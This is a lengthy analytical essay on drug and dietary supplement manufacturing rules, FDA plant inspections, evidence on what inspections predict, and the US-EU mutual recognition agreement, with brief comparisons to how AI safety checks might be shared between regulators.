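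The maker first writes specifications for the identity, purity, strength and composition of the finished product, with limits on contaminants. It also writes specifications for each ingredient and for any manufacturing step that needs control. Before using a dietary ingredient, it must run at least one test to confirm that the ingredient is what the supplier says it is. For strength and purity, it may rely on the supplier's certificate if it has confirmed the supplier's results and rechecks them periodically. It then tests finished batches, either all of them or a statistical sample, against some of the specifications. Quality control staff must reject anything that fails unless they approve a way to correct it, but they must always reject an ingredient that turns out to be the wrong substance. The maker must record all this, including why it thinks the tests it chose are enough.

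Much of this resembles the rules for drugs. But a drug's specification describes a product that helped patients in a trial, whereas a supplement company writes its own specification, which need not describe a product that has ever helped anyone. The eCFR defines a supplement's "quality" as consistently meeting the established specifications and contaminant limits, under proper manufacturing conditions. Its examples of complaints about quality include foul smells, under-filled containers, illness and wrong ingredients, but not a lack of effect. When the FDA issued the rule, it said its focus was "not on the inherent safety of the ingredients used". A capsule containing exactly the labelled amount of ephedra could have met such a standard.

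The FDA's instructions to inspectors, *Dietary Supplements* (2025), describe how the agency checks compliance. At a manufacturing plant, inspectors follow at least two finished products through the master recipe, batch records and test results. They also read at least three labels, search the company's website for illegal disease claims, tour the plant and review complaints and recalls. These checks can show whether the company set suitable specifications, used valid tests and has records of batches that passed, but not whether a supplement has any effect on the people who take it.

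### What inspectors and laboratories find

ConsumerLab.com, a company that tests supplements, obtained the FDA's inspection results for the year to September 2025 through a freedom of information request. According to its *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026), nearly half of the 800 sites received a Form 483 listing possible violations. The share among American sites was 47.6 per cent, down from 52 per cent in 2020 and 61.5 per cent in 2015. When the FDA last gave details, in 2020, one of the most common faults was failing to set specifications for the finished product, which leaves inspectors nothing to compare the product with.

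These figures probably make the industry look worse than it is, because the FDA gives priority to plants with past violations, no inspection history or risky products, and a Form 483 is not a final finding. They are not comparable with the 90 per cent of drug inspections that end acceptably, because that figure counts final classifications. The improvement since 2015 might also reflect a different choice of plants. The FDA usually inspects only 500 to 600 of the supply chain's more than 10,000 facilities a year, according to NutraIngredients' *Is FDA exploring how to leverage third-party audit information for cGMP compliance?* (2025). At that rate, it would take nearly 20 years to visit them all once.

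Laboratory tests suggest that many supplements are contaminated or inaccurately labelled. ConsumerLab.com finds that about one in five of the supplements it tests fail its quality standards, even though it concentrates on popular brands. Defender Network's *Choosing Supplements That Hit the Mark* describes a 2022 study that found inaccurate labels on 17 of 30 products sold for immune health. *Blood in Capsules* cites a study that found lead, mercury or arsenic above international limits in about a fifth of 193 Ayurvedic preparations (traditional Indian remedies) sold online. It also cites tests of 21 products labelled as the shrub *Acacia rigidula*, more than half of which contained an undeclared relative of amphetamine.

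Some companies add prescription drugs to their supplements on purpose. Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, counted 776 adulterated supplements in the FDA's warnings from 2007 to 2016, including a few that the agency had caught more than once. In 97.6 per cent of cases the label did not mention the drug. Most of the products were sold for sexual enhancement or weight loss. Of the 317 weight-loss products, 269 contained sibutramine, a drug withdrawn from the American market in 2010 because of its risks to the heart. The count does not show how common the practice is, because the FDA tests only some of the products on sale.

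Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules forbid such adulteration, but the companies responsible may never be inspected. Of the adulterated products the FDA found between 2014 and 2016, it found nearly three-quarters by sampling goods sold online or examining international mail. More than two-thirds of the products it found from 2012 onwards had no identified company behind them.

The sexual enhancement products show why a test of effect could not replace a check on contents. Four-fifths of the adulterated ones contained sildenafil, the active ingredient of Viagra, or a close chemical relative. Many probably worked, and a short trial that measured only erections might have produced excellent results. But sildenafil can lower blood pressure dangerously in men who take nitrates, and a man who avoids Viagra for that reason may choose a "natural" product instead. A trial designed to detect this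 interaction could reveal the danger, but a chemist could do so much faster by comparing the capsule's contents with its label.

These studies show that there is plenty of harm for the rule to prevent. None of them compares contamination before and after 2007, so they don't show how much harm it has prevented.

### Two supplements that failed in trials

Companies often sell ginkgo, an extract of ginkgo tree leaves, with the claim that it maintains memory. The consumer group CSPI (the Center for Science in the Public Interest) describes a government-funded trial in which researchers randomly assigned some 3,000 older adults to take either 120 milligrams of ginkgo or a placebo twice a day for an average of six years. The groups did not differ in memory, attention, executive function (roughly, planning and self-control) or any other outcome.

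Several large randomised trials have found, with few exceptions, that fish oil does not prevent cardiovascular events, according to Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*. Nearly 20 per cent of Americans with disease caused by clogged arteries still take it, most of them for their hearts.

Guaranteeing the full dose of an ineffective supplement does little for health, as with the ineffective drugs sold before 1962. A ginkgo capsule with only half the labelled amount cheats the buyer but doesn't deprive them of any benefit to memory, whereas a weak iron tablet could leave someone's iron deficiency untreated.

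### What buyers believe

The manufacturing rules could create false assurance if buyers take them as a sign that supplements work. Surveys show that many buyers do misunderstand the rules. In the summer of 2014 the FDA commissioned telephone interviews with 2,480 adults. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *2014 FDA Health and Diet Survey*, reported the answers of two groups of supplement users:

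| Belief about the product | Correct? | Users of vitamins or minerals only (548 people) | Users of herbal and other supplements (457 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sets manufacturing standards | Yes | 57 per cent | 27 per cent |
| The government approves it before sale | No | 54 per cent | 24 per cent |

Most vitamin users believed, correctly, that there were manufacturing standards and, wrongly, that the products were approved. Most herbal users believed neither. Within each group the two beliefs were almost equally common. Perhaps people answer both questions from a general impression of whether the government oversees a product. Some may also assume approval because they know about the manufacturing standards, as false assurance would predict. The published totals don't show whether the same people said yes to both questions, so we can't tell from them whether either explanation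 is right.

*U.S. Voters Demand Action* (2025) reports a more recent survey, in which a polling firm interviewed 1,169 voters online for the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA), a trade group for makers of supplements and non-prescription medicines. About 88 per cent were confident that supplements are safe, and about 48 per cent believed that the government regulates them. The government does regulate them, but CHPA reports that most consumers wrongly assume the rules are the same as for drugs. CHPA was using the poll to campaign for changes to the 1994 law. The reforms listed in its *Voter Insights* (2025) include a compulsory register of products and outside audits of manufacturing, but no requirement to prove that a product works.

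Confusion about efficacy may be less common than confusion about safety. In a survey of American soldiers, *Confidence in the efficacy and safety of dietary supplements*, only 3.8 per cent thought the government requires supplements to work as promised, though nearly half did not know. About 30 per cent thought it requires them to be safe. They were partly right, since selling an unsafe supplement is illegal, but nobody has to show that a product is safe before it is sold.

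None of this shows that GMP causes the false beliefs. To test that, researchers could show some buyers a supplement with a GMP seal and others the same supplement without one, then ask both groups whether it works. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest is a Malaysian study of cosmetics, *The Influence of GMP Logo Inclusion in Influencer Posts* (Noor Mohd, Wan Kamarulbaharin and colleagues, 2026), which showed participants an influencer's advertisement with or without a GMP logo and analysed 100 valid responses. The average rating was 4.52 with the logo and 2.77 without it, a very large difference. But the rating combined credibility, perceived safety and willingness to buy, so we can't tell from it whether people thought the product would work better. The effect may also shrink in larger studies, since *The Seal of Approval* (Murphy, 2018) found that research on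 third-party seals in general has had mixed results.

In *Testing as a Catalyst for Confidence* (2026), a survey published by the supplement-testing programme INFORMED, about 40 per cent of British and American consumers agreed that verified ingredients gave them confidence that a supplement works as intended. This confidence is partly reasonable, because a capsule without its active ingredient can't work as intended, but it is mistaken if nobody has shown that the ingredient works.

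Labels are a better-documented cause of false belief. Assadourian and colleagues showed 4,403 adults randomly assigned labels for fish oil or for an invented supplement, Viadin H. About 40 per cent of those who saw a heart claim on Viadin H thought it would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with roughly 20 per cent of those who saw a brain claim. For fish oil, 54 per cent thought so even when the label made no health claim, and "supports heart health" raised the figure to 62.5 per cent, so most of the belief in fish oil evidently did not come from the label.

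### Whether the rules help people who take something useless

The industry presents manufacturing standards as protection for buyers, regardless of whether a product works. NSF, which inspects and certifies supplement makers, expects that most major retailers will eventually demand "proof of product quality", meaning GMP compliance, laboratory tests or both. The head of CHPA also speaks of safety and quality. They have a good case, because lead in a herb does the same harm whether or not the herb works.

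Manufacturing rules and quality seals do less good if they persuade more people to take supplements, because someone who never takes a useless supplement also avoids any contaminants in it. This effect probably does not cancel the benefit. More than half of American adults take supplements, and 59 per cent of the herbal users in the 2014 survey thought the government set no manufacturing standards, so the federal rules are unlikely to have reassured them. A visible seal might have more influence, but nobody has measured how many extra purchases it causes.

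Supplements therefore strongly support the weaker reading of the claim. A passed inspection is no evidence that ginkgo helps memory, because neither the specification nor the inspection depends on whether it does. Supplements also count against the stronger reading, since checks for lead and hidden drugs are useful even for products that have never been through a trial. But doctors already understood these hazards, as they did the phenobarbital in Winthrop's tablets, so supplements give little reason to expect the same protection from checking a step whose effect nobody knows.

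## What inspections of drug and device plants have been found to predict

The case for factory inspections has so far rested on a few disasters, the opinions of people who worked in the system, and common sense about lead and hidden drugs. It would be stronger if plants that passed an inspection went on to make fewer faulty products than plants that failed. Few researchers have checked this by comparing inspection results with what happened afterwards, and most of those who did looked at recalls and shortages, because nobody keeps a full count of patients injured by badly made drugs.

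### Recalls of medical devices

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) noted in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* that "surprisingly little research" had examined the subject. They combined inspection and product recall records from 2000 to 2006 for plants that made medical devices, not drugs. The FDA sorts drug and device inspections into the same three classifications, but device inspectors also check how a company designs its products, so the findings may not apply fully to drug plants.

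The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the *hazard* of a recall. The hazard is roughly the chance that a plant recalls a product today, given how many days have passed since its last inspection. Each time a plant recalled something, the researchers in effect compared it with other plants that had gone just as long since an inspection. From these comparisons, they estimated how much each characteristic, such as a bad inspection result, multiplied the hazard. A plant stayed in the comparison after a recall because it might have another.

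Inspection results predicted recalls. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* estimates recall hazards from 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, adjusting for the number and type of a plant's products, its past recalls and other differences. Compared with plants that needed official action, the hazard was about a third lower for plants that needed no action and about a quarter lower for plants in the middle category.

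Inspections predicted recalls less well when the same investigator kept returning to a plant. Compared with the first visit, the recall hazard was 21 per cent higher on the second and 57 per cent higher on the third, regardless of the inspection result. Each return visit also removed roughly half of the gap in hazard between the best and worst classifications, so a good result soon had little predictive value. Investigators made only 171 third visits, so the estimates for those visits are less certain.

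Ball and colleagues checked whether the FDA was sending the same investigators back to the worst plants, and found that neither a plant's previous classification nor its recent recalls predicted repeat visits. Returning investigators did not give the worst classification noticeably less often. Consecutive visits by the same investigator were associated with a higher recall hazard, but the hazard was about 40 per cent lower when someone else had inspected the plant in between. Experience at other plants made almost no difference. The researchers therefore proposed rotating investigators among plants, to keep their general experience while avoiding too much familiarity with one site.

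Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. Companies usually issue them voluntarily, and a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would keep selling. Only 80 of the 2,863 recalls were in class I, which the FDA reserves for products that could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone.

The evidence for drug plants is cruder. Mezher (2019), in *OPQ Reports on State of Drug Quality in FY2018*, describes a score from 1 to 10 that the FDA calculates from a plant's past ten years of inspections. The average plant scored 7.5, while manufacturers associated with recalls averaged 5.9. However, the FDA sometimes inspects a plant because of a recall, and a bad result lowers the plant's score, so some low scores may have followed the recalls instead of predicting them.

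### What a bad result does to a plant

A bad inspection result may also affect a plant's later production. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that drug shortages tended to begin soon after plants received the FDA's worst classification. This suggested that the required repairs were disrupting production, and that strict inspections could harm patients by leaving them without a drug.

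Wang, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, reached the opposite conclusion. A badly run plant is likely both to fail its inspection and to run short of drugs, so a simple comparison can't show whether the failed inspection caused the shortage. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the inspection result but has no other influence on shortages. A textbook example is an unusually strict inspector whom the agency assigned by chance. Any change in shortages associated with the instrument must then come from the inspection result.

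The researchers used about 20 years of FDA inspection records and a list of shortages kept by pharmacists. According to *Study* (Koon, 2025), an article from the university of two of the researchers, the worst inspection classification made a shortage in the following 12 months 96.4 per cent less likely, and the middle classification made it 77.2 per cent less likely. The researchers think that plants fix production problems along with quality problems once an inspection exposes them.

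Effects this large call for some caution, because they would mean that a bad inspection result prevents nearly all the shortages that would otherwise follow. The estimate also assumes that the instrument affects shortages only through inspection results, which data can't fully confirm. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Shortages also measure failures of supply, not of quality, and a plant could produce contaminated tablets without causing a shortage.

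If a bad inspection result leads a plant to improve, studies like the one on devices will tend to underrate inspections, because a plant that fails, repairs its equipment and then has no recalls looks like a false alarm in the data.

### The pause during the pandemic

In March 2020 the FDA stopped most inspections because of COVID-19, while companies kept making and importing drugs. *FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023) covers inspections from 2012 to 2022. In 2022 the agency still carried out 79 per cent fewer foreign inspections and 35 per cent fewer domestic ones than in 2019.

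Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that 14 per cent of the FDA's domestic inspections and 9 per cent of its foreign ones received the worst classification in 2019, and that both shares had doubled by 2021. The doubling can't be generalised to all drug plants, because the plants that the FDA chose to inspect during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely as the others to have a history of problems.

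The researchers also found, more usefully, that plants complied less well the longer they had gone without an inspection. This is evidence that inspections influence behaviour between visits. Ridley said in Fuqua School of Business' *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* that makers of generic drugs face intense competition and have a reason to save money on quality, "especially if no one is watching." But the researchers measured compliance by the result of the next inspection, which checks whether a plant follows required processes. They did not test whether drugs from plants that had gone longer without an inspection were any worse.

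### Plants that passed and then recalled products

For *When Medicine Makes Patients Sicker*, journalists at Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) matched FDA recall notices with inspection records from the beginning of 2013 to October 2018. They found 65 plants that had recalled nearly 300 products within 12 months of passing an inspection. The products included an HIV drug containing particles of silicone rubber and almost 12,000 boxes of the painkiller naproxen that actually contained another painkiller, ibuprofen.

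Companies recalled about 8,000 medicines over the same period, so these were under 4 per cent of the total. That share is not the inspections' error rate, because more than 2,500 plants had gone over five years without an inspection and so could not have had a recall soon after passing one. Calculating how often a pass is wrong would also require the number of plants that passed and had no recall, which KHN did not report.

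The FDA told KHN that a recall does not mean its inspections have failed, and that not all recalls result from poor manufacturing practice. Its own figures support the second point. According to GMP Publishing, the agency attributed about half of recalls to GMP deficiencies in the fiscal years 2020 to 2023, and only 24 per cent in 2024. (The FDA's fiscal year ends in September.)

One of the 65 plants, run by PharmaTech in Florida, is harder to excuse. It made a liquid stool softener that hospitals gave to many patients, including small children. FDA inspectors visited in March 2016 and cited no problems, which the chief executive called a sign of the company's "commitment to world-class quality." Doctors at a children's hospital in Texas had already noticed an unusual cluster of infections with *Burkholderia cepacia*, a bacterium found in untreated water. By July, staff there had traced the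 infections to the stool softener.

The FDA then inspected the plant again, for 36 days. It found the bacterium in water the company used to clean equipment and make its liquid products, and concluded that the drugs had been contaminated since 2015. The plant had therefore passed an earlier inspection while it was making contaminated medicine. Public health officials counted 63 confirmed and 45 suspected infections in 12 states. PharmaTech has denied liability in the lawsuits that followed.

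The hazard was an ordinary one of the type that GMP exists to prevent, and inspectors found it once they knew what to look for and had five weeks to look. Dinesh Thakur, a drug-quality specialist who has worked for manufacturers, told KHN that an inspection is a snapshot. A plant may make a dozen drugs, and only one may be in production during the visit.

### Falsified records and an unknown impurity

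Thakur had exposed quality problems at Ranbaxy, a large generic drug maker where he once worked. The company pleaded guilty in 2013 and paid $500 million. Its offences included making false statements to the FDA about when it had tested the shelf life of its drugs.

An ordinary inspection can easily miss this kind of fraud. Investigators can't watch a test that supposedly took place six months earlier, and if the log has the right entries in the right order, they can't tell from it whether anyone performed the test. David Gortler, a former FDA medical officer, told KHN that "anybody can write down anything on a piece of paper." Inspectors do sometimes find signs of deception. In 2016, they found that employees at a Hetero Labs plant in India had been shredding documents in the middle of the night. But KHN found that many cases come to light only when an employee speaks up.

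Advance notice makes concealment easier. Nearly 90 per cent of the FDA's foreign inspections in fiscal 2023 were announced, according to Fortune (2024), and Thakur says that many companies stage-manage the visit. The FDA has been running a pilot programme in India and China that compares about 250 unannounced inspections with about 250 announced ones, which should show whether surprise visits uncover more violations. The FDA counts an inspection with up to 72 hours' warning as unannounced. In 2025 it decided to use unannounced inspections more widely without waiting for the final results, and RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that their number has since risen.

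Even honest records can omit a problem that nobody has thought to test for. In July 2018 the first of many companies recalled valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure, because some tablets contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which can cause cancer. Much of the suspicion fell on Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made the active ingredient. The FDA had inspected its plant in 2017 and found rust, deteriorating equipment and staff who dismissed problematic test results, but it did not find NDMA.

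The impurity apparently came from a change in the chemical process, according to an FDA statement reproduced in American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation*. NDMA is difficult to detect, and FDA scientists had to develop a new test for it. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, adds that NDMA did not show up in the standard laboratory results that investigators review. FDA officials admitted that neither regulators nor the industry had fully understood how the process could produce it.

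An inspector in 2017 could therefore have compared every batch with its specification and found no discrepancy. As at Massengill, though on a smaller scale, the fault lay in what the company had specified and tested for. Better adherence to GMP might still have helped, because GMP requires companies to investigate odd test results and this plant was not doing so properly. It isn't clear whether investigating the results it dismissed would have revealed the NDMA. Before the new round of inspections, plants making drugs of this class scored an average of 7.4 on the FDA's scale, almost the same as the average for all plants.

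The danger to each patient was small. FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products* says the impurities may have been in the tablets for up to four years. The agency estimated that if 8,000 people had taken the highest dose every day for those four years, one more of them might get cancer, as quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA announces commitment to resolve safety issue with ARB medications*. Most patients took in much less of the impurities. But it would be practically impossible for a doctor to notice a risk that small, and only chemical testing could have revealed it.

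Testing finished products avoids the problem of false records, because the tester does not rely on what the company wrote down. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025 describes tests of more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products for diethylene glycol (the poison in Massengill's elixir) and a related chemical. None exceeded the safety limit. This is reassuring about two poisons that testers now know to look for, but the same test would not have found NDMA.

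### How many plants the FDA can inspect

The value of inspections also depends on how often they happen. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) counted 1,065 inspections in fiscal 2023, 36 per cent fewer than in 2019, for more than 4,000 listed plants. From October 2021 to June 2024 the FDA hired 105 investigators into its general pool and lost 105. Seven of its nine investigator posts in China were vacant. Investigators left because of the travel, the pay, the workload and poor training, and many of those remaining were inexperienced.

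Inspection numbers have since recovered. The FDA carried out 1,248 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 972 the year before. Unlike GAO's count, this one leaves out visits made to decide on new drug applications. Almost all of the increase was in the United States, while foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546. The agency now lists 5,953 sites, including 1,704 that make medical gases, so at the 2025 rate it would take nearly five years to visit each one once. In FDA (2026), an August article on its inspection work, agency officials acknowledge that travel demands can limit how many inspections they complete.

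The results for 2025 were also worse than the FDA's general figure of over 90 per cent acceptable. About 18 per cent of inspections, including a few by foreign regulators, received the worst classification. The share was 21.6 per cent in the United States and only 8 per cent in China. Chinese plants may have been better, but American plants are also more likely to receive a surprise visit, and the FDA may have chosen plants differently in the two countries. It is hard to know which explanation is right without an independent measure of the drugs' quality.

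### Whether a violation matters to patients

The FDA sometimes finds serious violations at a foreign factory and still allows the factory's drugs into the United States. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Hwang, 2025), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that over a dozen years the agency granted exemptions to at least 22 foreign factories that had broken critical manufacturing standards. Inspectors described a "cascade of failure" at one of them. The FDA barred that factory from the American market but exempted more than 20 of its drugs.

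The trade association for generic drug makers, AAM, replied in a 2026 position statement that the agency typically does this only when a ban could cause or worsen a shortage and patients would have no alternative. The manufacturer may also have to hire an outside consultant to check the product before releasing it. AAM argues that a shortage can kill people, whereas the risk of injury from a particular GMP violation "may be small". It also repeats the FDA's point that a violation doesn't necessarily mean there is anything wrong with the drug.

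This argument is reasonable and consistent with the evidence from devices. Even plants with the worst classification had a recall hazard only about one and a half times that of the best, and few recalls were for the most dangerous defects. But an average across all violations is not much help in deciding about one factory, because violations vary greatly in severity. A missing signature may harm nobody, while untreated water in a liquid medicine given to sick infants can be disastrous.

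AAM also opposes broad testing of drugs already on sale unless there is a specific reason for suspicion, because it thinks poorly validated tests would produce false alarms. It warns against judging quality from reports of side effects, since patients may fall ill for reasons unrelated to the drug. Both cautions have some basis, but together they would leave the public with few ways to find out whether the risk from violations really is small. Well-validated tests on random samples from plants with good and bad inspection results would address most of the first objection and test AAM's claim directly.

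These studies therefore provide some evidence about the outcomes of GMP, but they measured defects, recalls and shortages, not whether the drugs worked. A well-run plant making ineffective phenylephrine tablets would have counted as a success in all of them.

The evidence about inspections also came late. Ball and colleagues published their study 55 years after Congress wrote GMP into law in 1962. The study depended on years of inspection results and recalls that the FDA had recorded without knowing how well the results predicted the recalls. If the FDA had waited for proof before inspecting plants, there would have been no results to study.

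## How Europe and the United States rely on each other's plant inspections

The FDA cannot visit every plant that supplies American patients, so it also uses other countries' inspections. Since November 2017, under a mutual recognition agreement, the United States and the European Union have each accepted the other's routine good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections in place of their own. The agreement is a working example of what some people propose for AI, where regulators in one country would accept checks on procedure carried out by inspectors in another.

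The United States and the EU took nearly twenty years to reach a working agreement on inspections. They signed a first version in 1998 but never fully implemented it. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same plant in the same year, even if it had a strong record. In 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its audits of member countries' inspectorates, and in 2017 the two sides amended the 1998 agreement.

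### How the agreement works

Drug inspectors in the EU work for national authorities, so the FDA assessed each country separately. The agreement, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative as the *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, sets seven criteria. An authority must manage conflicts of interest, evaluate and reduce risks, oversee the plants in its territory, employ trained inspectors, and have enough resources, the legal power to inspect and the ability to act against bad drugs. Its procedures don't have to be identical to the FDA's.

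The FDA began its assessment of each national authority by observing an EU audit of that authority. The auditors used 78 indicators and watched the authority's inspectors examine a drug plant. The authority then sent the FDA four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors involved, its written procedures, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and a list of the plants it oversees. The EU assessed the FDA by auditing it and comparing the two sides' manufacturing rules, and finished in mid-2017.

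The FDA recognised the European authorities in batches. Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain and Sweden were among the first, on 1 November 2017, and Slovakia was the last, on 11 July 2019. The agreement would have lapsed four days later if the FDA had not finished its assessments. Some recognitions are partial. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a list of the recognised authorities, excludes sterile drugs from Malta's recognition and limits Slovakia's to certain active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. These exceptions suggest that the FDA did not approve the authorities automatically.

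Each side normally accepts a recognised authority's reports on plants in that authority's own territory. Under the agreement, accepting a report means only "to rely on the factual findings in such document". Each side still decides for itself how to respond. The FDA might respond to violations with a warning letter, which is advisory, while a European authority might issue a statement of non-compliance, which bars the plant's products from sale in the EU. If the FDA wants a report on a plant that makes a drug already on sale, the European authority has 30 days to send it. Either side can also ask the other to carry out a new inspection, and can inspect the plant itself if the other declines.

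Since July 2019, the agreement has also let EU importers rely on tests done in the United States instead of retesting American medicines on arrival, provided that each batch comes with a certificate from its manufacturer. The two sides warn each other about defects, recalls, counterfeits and possible serious shortages, so they share some evidence of problems that arose after an inspection.

Either side can reject an inspection report from the other if it contains inconsistencies or if products on sale have turned out to be defective, but it must give its reasons. It can also suspend its recognition of an authority. Either side can send its own inspectors into the other's territory, although this is supposed to be exceptional, and it must give written notice and let the local authority come along. To stay recognised, each European authority must undergo an audit every five to six years, which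 the FDA may observe.

The FDA still inspects plants in Europe. *Despite MRA*, an article on why it does so, reports that the number of inspections covered by the FDA's recognition agreements rose from 144 in 2022 to 187 in 2023, while the FDA's drug inspections rose from 548 to 776. These figures count inspections and don't measure whether the agreements affected drug quality.

The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) describes the arrangement as of June 2026. The FDA finished assessing the European authorities for veterinary medicines in May. Since 1 October 2025, European authorities have also been allowed to rely on FDA inspections of plants outside the United States, such as those in India or China. They decide case by case whether to do so, and may postpone an inspection they would normally carry out while reviewing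 a drug application.

The agreement still excludes human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. The two sides were due to consider adding them by July 2022 but postponed the decision because of the pandemic. The EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*, updated in June 2026, says the two sides have yet to agree on a new date.

### What each side still decides for itself

The agreement covers how companies make drugs. It does not require either side to accept the other's conclusion that a drug works or that its benefits outweigh its risks, so a company that wants to sell a new drug in both markets needs two approvals. The FDA decides in the United States. In the EU, the EMA gives an opinion on most new drugs and the European Commission makes the binding decision (Lau and Seifert, 2025, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*).

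Pre-approval inspections have also been harder to share. The FDA explains that it must tailor each one to the application and meet a legal deadline. The two sides started planning in 2019 to rely on each other's, but had put the work on hold by 2021. An authority can still ask its counterpart to carry out an inspection.

Europe and the United States reached opposite decisions on a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Its developer, Amylyx, called the drug Relyvrio in the United States and Albrioza in Europe. The main evidence was a single trial in which 137 patients took the drug or a placebo for 24 weeks. Doctors measured how quickly the patients lost abilities such as speaking, eating and breathing normally.

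The FDA approved the drug in September 2022. Its reviewers found that patients on the drug had declined more slowly. In a later analysis those patients also lived longer, and the reviewers counted this as confirmatory evidence. They acknowledged more uncertainty than usual but wrote that "this level of uncertainty is acceptable in this instance", given the severity of the disease and the lack of good treatments. Sasinowski and Valentine, two lawyers who had advised the company, quote the reviewers in *A Historic Day in Drug Development* (2022).

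The EMA recommended refusal in June 2023 and confirmed its decision in October. The EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Albrioza* (2023) explains that the trial did not show convincingly that the drug slowed the disease, and that the survival data were unreliable because of how the company had collected and analysed them. The two agencies may not have had identical evidence. According to an FDA briefing document, for example, the company had sent the FDA some laboratory results from a study of the drug in Alzheimer's disease. But both agencies relied mainly on data from the same 137 patients.

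In a larger trial that followed 664 patients for 48 weeks, the drug did not slow the disease compared with placebo, as Alzforum's *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS* reported. Amylyx stopped selling the drug in October 2024. The FDA's *Amylyx Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of New Drug Application for RELYVRIO* (2025) withdrew approval in August 2025 at the company's request.

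The EMA was right about this drug, but that does not show that its general policy is better. An agency that approves promising drugs for fatal diseases on thin evidence will sometimes approve a useless one, and the FDA had openly accepted that risk. The Pink Sheet trade press report *Tolerating False Positives* quotes the head of the FDA's neuroscience office on the need to tolerate more uncertainty when making a "subjective decision on approval".

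Such clear splits are fairly rare. Lau and Seifert counted 185 new drugs that only the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and 42 that only the EMA approved, but many of these probably do not reflect disagreement. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, examined 814 FDA approvals of drugs for rare diseases. The EMA had not authorised 271 of them by the end of 2023, but it had refused only nine. Companies had apparently never applied for most of the others. An earlier study by Kashoki and colleagues, which Lau and Seifert summarise, found that the agencies agreed on 91 to 98 per cent of the 107 applications it compared. Most disagreements were over how to interpret the evidence of efficacy.

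The two agencies agree less often at an earlier stage, when they decide which experimental drugs deserve extra help and faster review. *Considering Global Development* compared 176 requests that companies had made to both agencies and found the same outcome in only 64 per cent. Internal records for 58 of the products on which the agencies differed showed that the companies had submitted different data in just seven cases. Some of the other disagreements came from differences in the two programmes' rules or in the treatments already available. Even so, two competent regulators can often reach different conclusions from the same early data.

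### Why inspection findings cross borders more easily

European and American inspectors can use each other's reports partly because they work to similar written standards. This similarity is largely due to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of more than 50 authorities, including the FDA, that develops common manufacturing standards and inspection methods. PIC/S grew out of a 1970 convention on recognising drug plant inspections, according to *Harmonizing health*. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* notes that PIC/S members do not have to accept each other's inspections. Despite these common standards, the FDA still wanted to see how each European authority applied them.

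Inspectors also report mostly on things another inspector could have seen, such as a dirty tank or a missing test result. Two inspections of the same plant can still differ, but the two authorities can then ask what each inspector saw and when.

A company can also send the same clinical trial results to both agencies, but deciding whether those results are good enough is harder. How uncertain the evidence is remains a scientific question, and the FDA and the EMA disagreed about it when they reviewed the ALS survival data. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* therefore goes too far in arguing that accepting or rejecting uncertainty about a drug is purely a matter of preference. But the agencies could have disagreed about approval even if they had judged the evidence identically.

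Suppose both agencies think a drug has a 40 per cent chance of working. If one agency considers rejecting a working drug twice as bad as approving a useless one, it should approve any drug with more than a one-in-three chance of working, so it approves this one. If the other considers the two mistakes equally bad, it should require a chance above one in two, so it refuses. More factory inspections would not resolve this, because the agencies disagree about how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

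Values also affect how regulators respond to inspections, for instance when they must choose between a badly made drug and a shortage. The agreement avoids this problem by having each side accept the other's factual findings but keep its own enforcement powers. Under a similar AI agreement, governments could accept a foreign report that a developer had run certain safety tests and still decide for themselves whether to allow the model. They would probably disagree about approvals more often than drug regulators do, because there is much less evidence about what makes an AI model safe.

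### What an AI agreement would lack

When the FDA accepts a European report on a plant, it usually already has evidence from its own review that the plant's drugs work. The report adds evidence that the plant makes them properly. A government that accepted a foreign report on an AI developer's safety procedure would often have only the report, without separate evidence that the procedure works. This supports the weaker reading of the claim, that passing a check is by itself little evidence of safety.

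Recognition of inspections does not depend on evidence that the products work. The agreement covers homeopathic products, and companies can sell many of these on both sides of the Atlantic without proving that they work. The EU's separate agreements with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland also cover drugs intended for clinical trials, although the Australian one leaves out the earliest phase. Nobody yet knows whether those drugs work, but participants still benefit if the capsules contain the right substance in the right amount. This suggests that such checks can be worth doing without evidence that the product works. The risk of false assurance is also lower in a trial, because participants should know that the drug is experimental, and doctors are watching them for harm.

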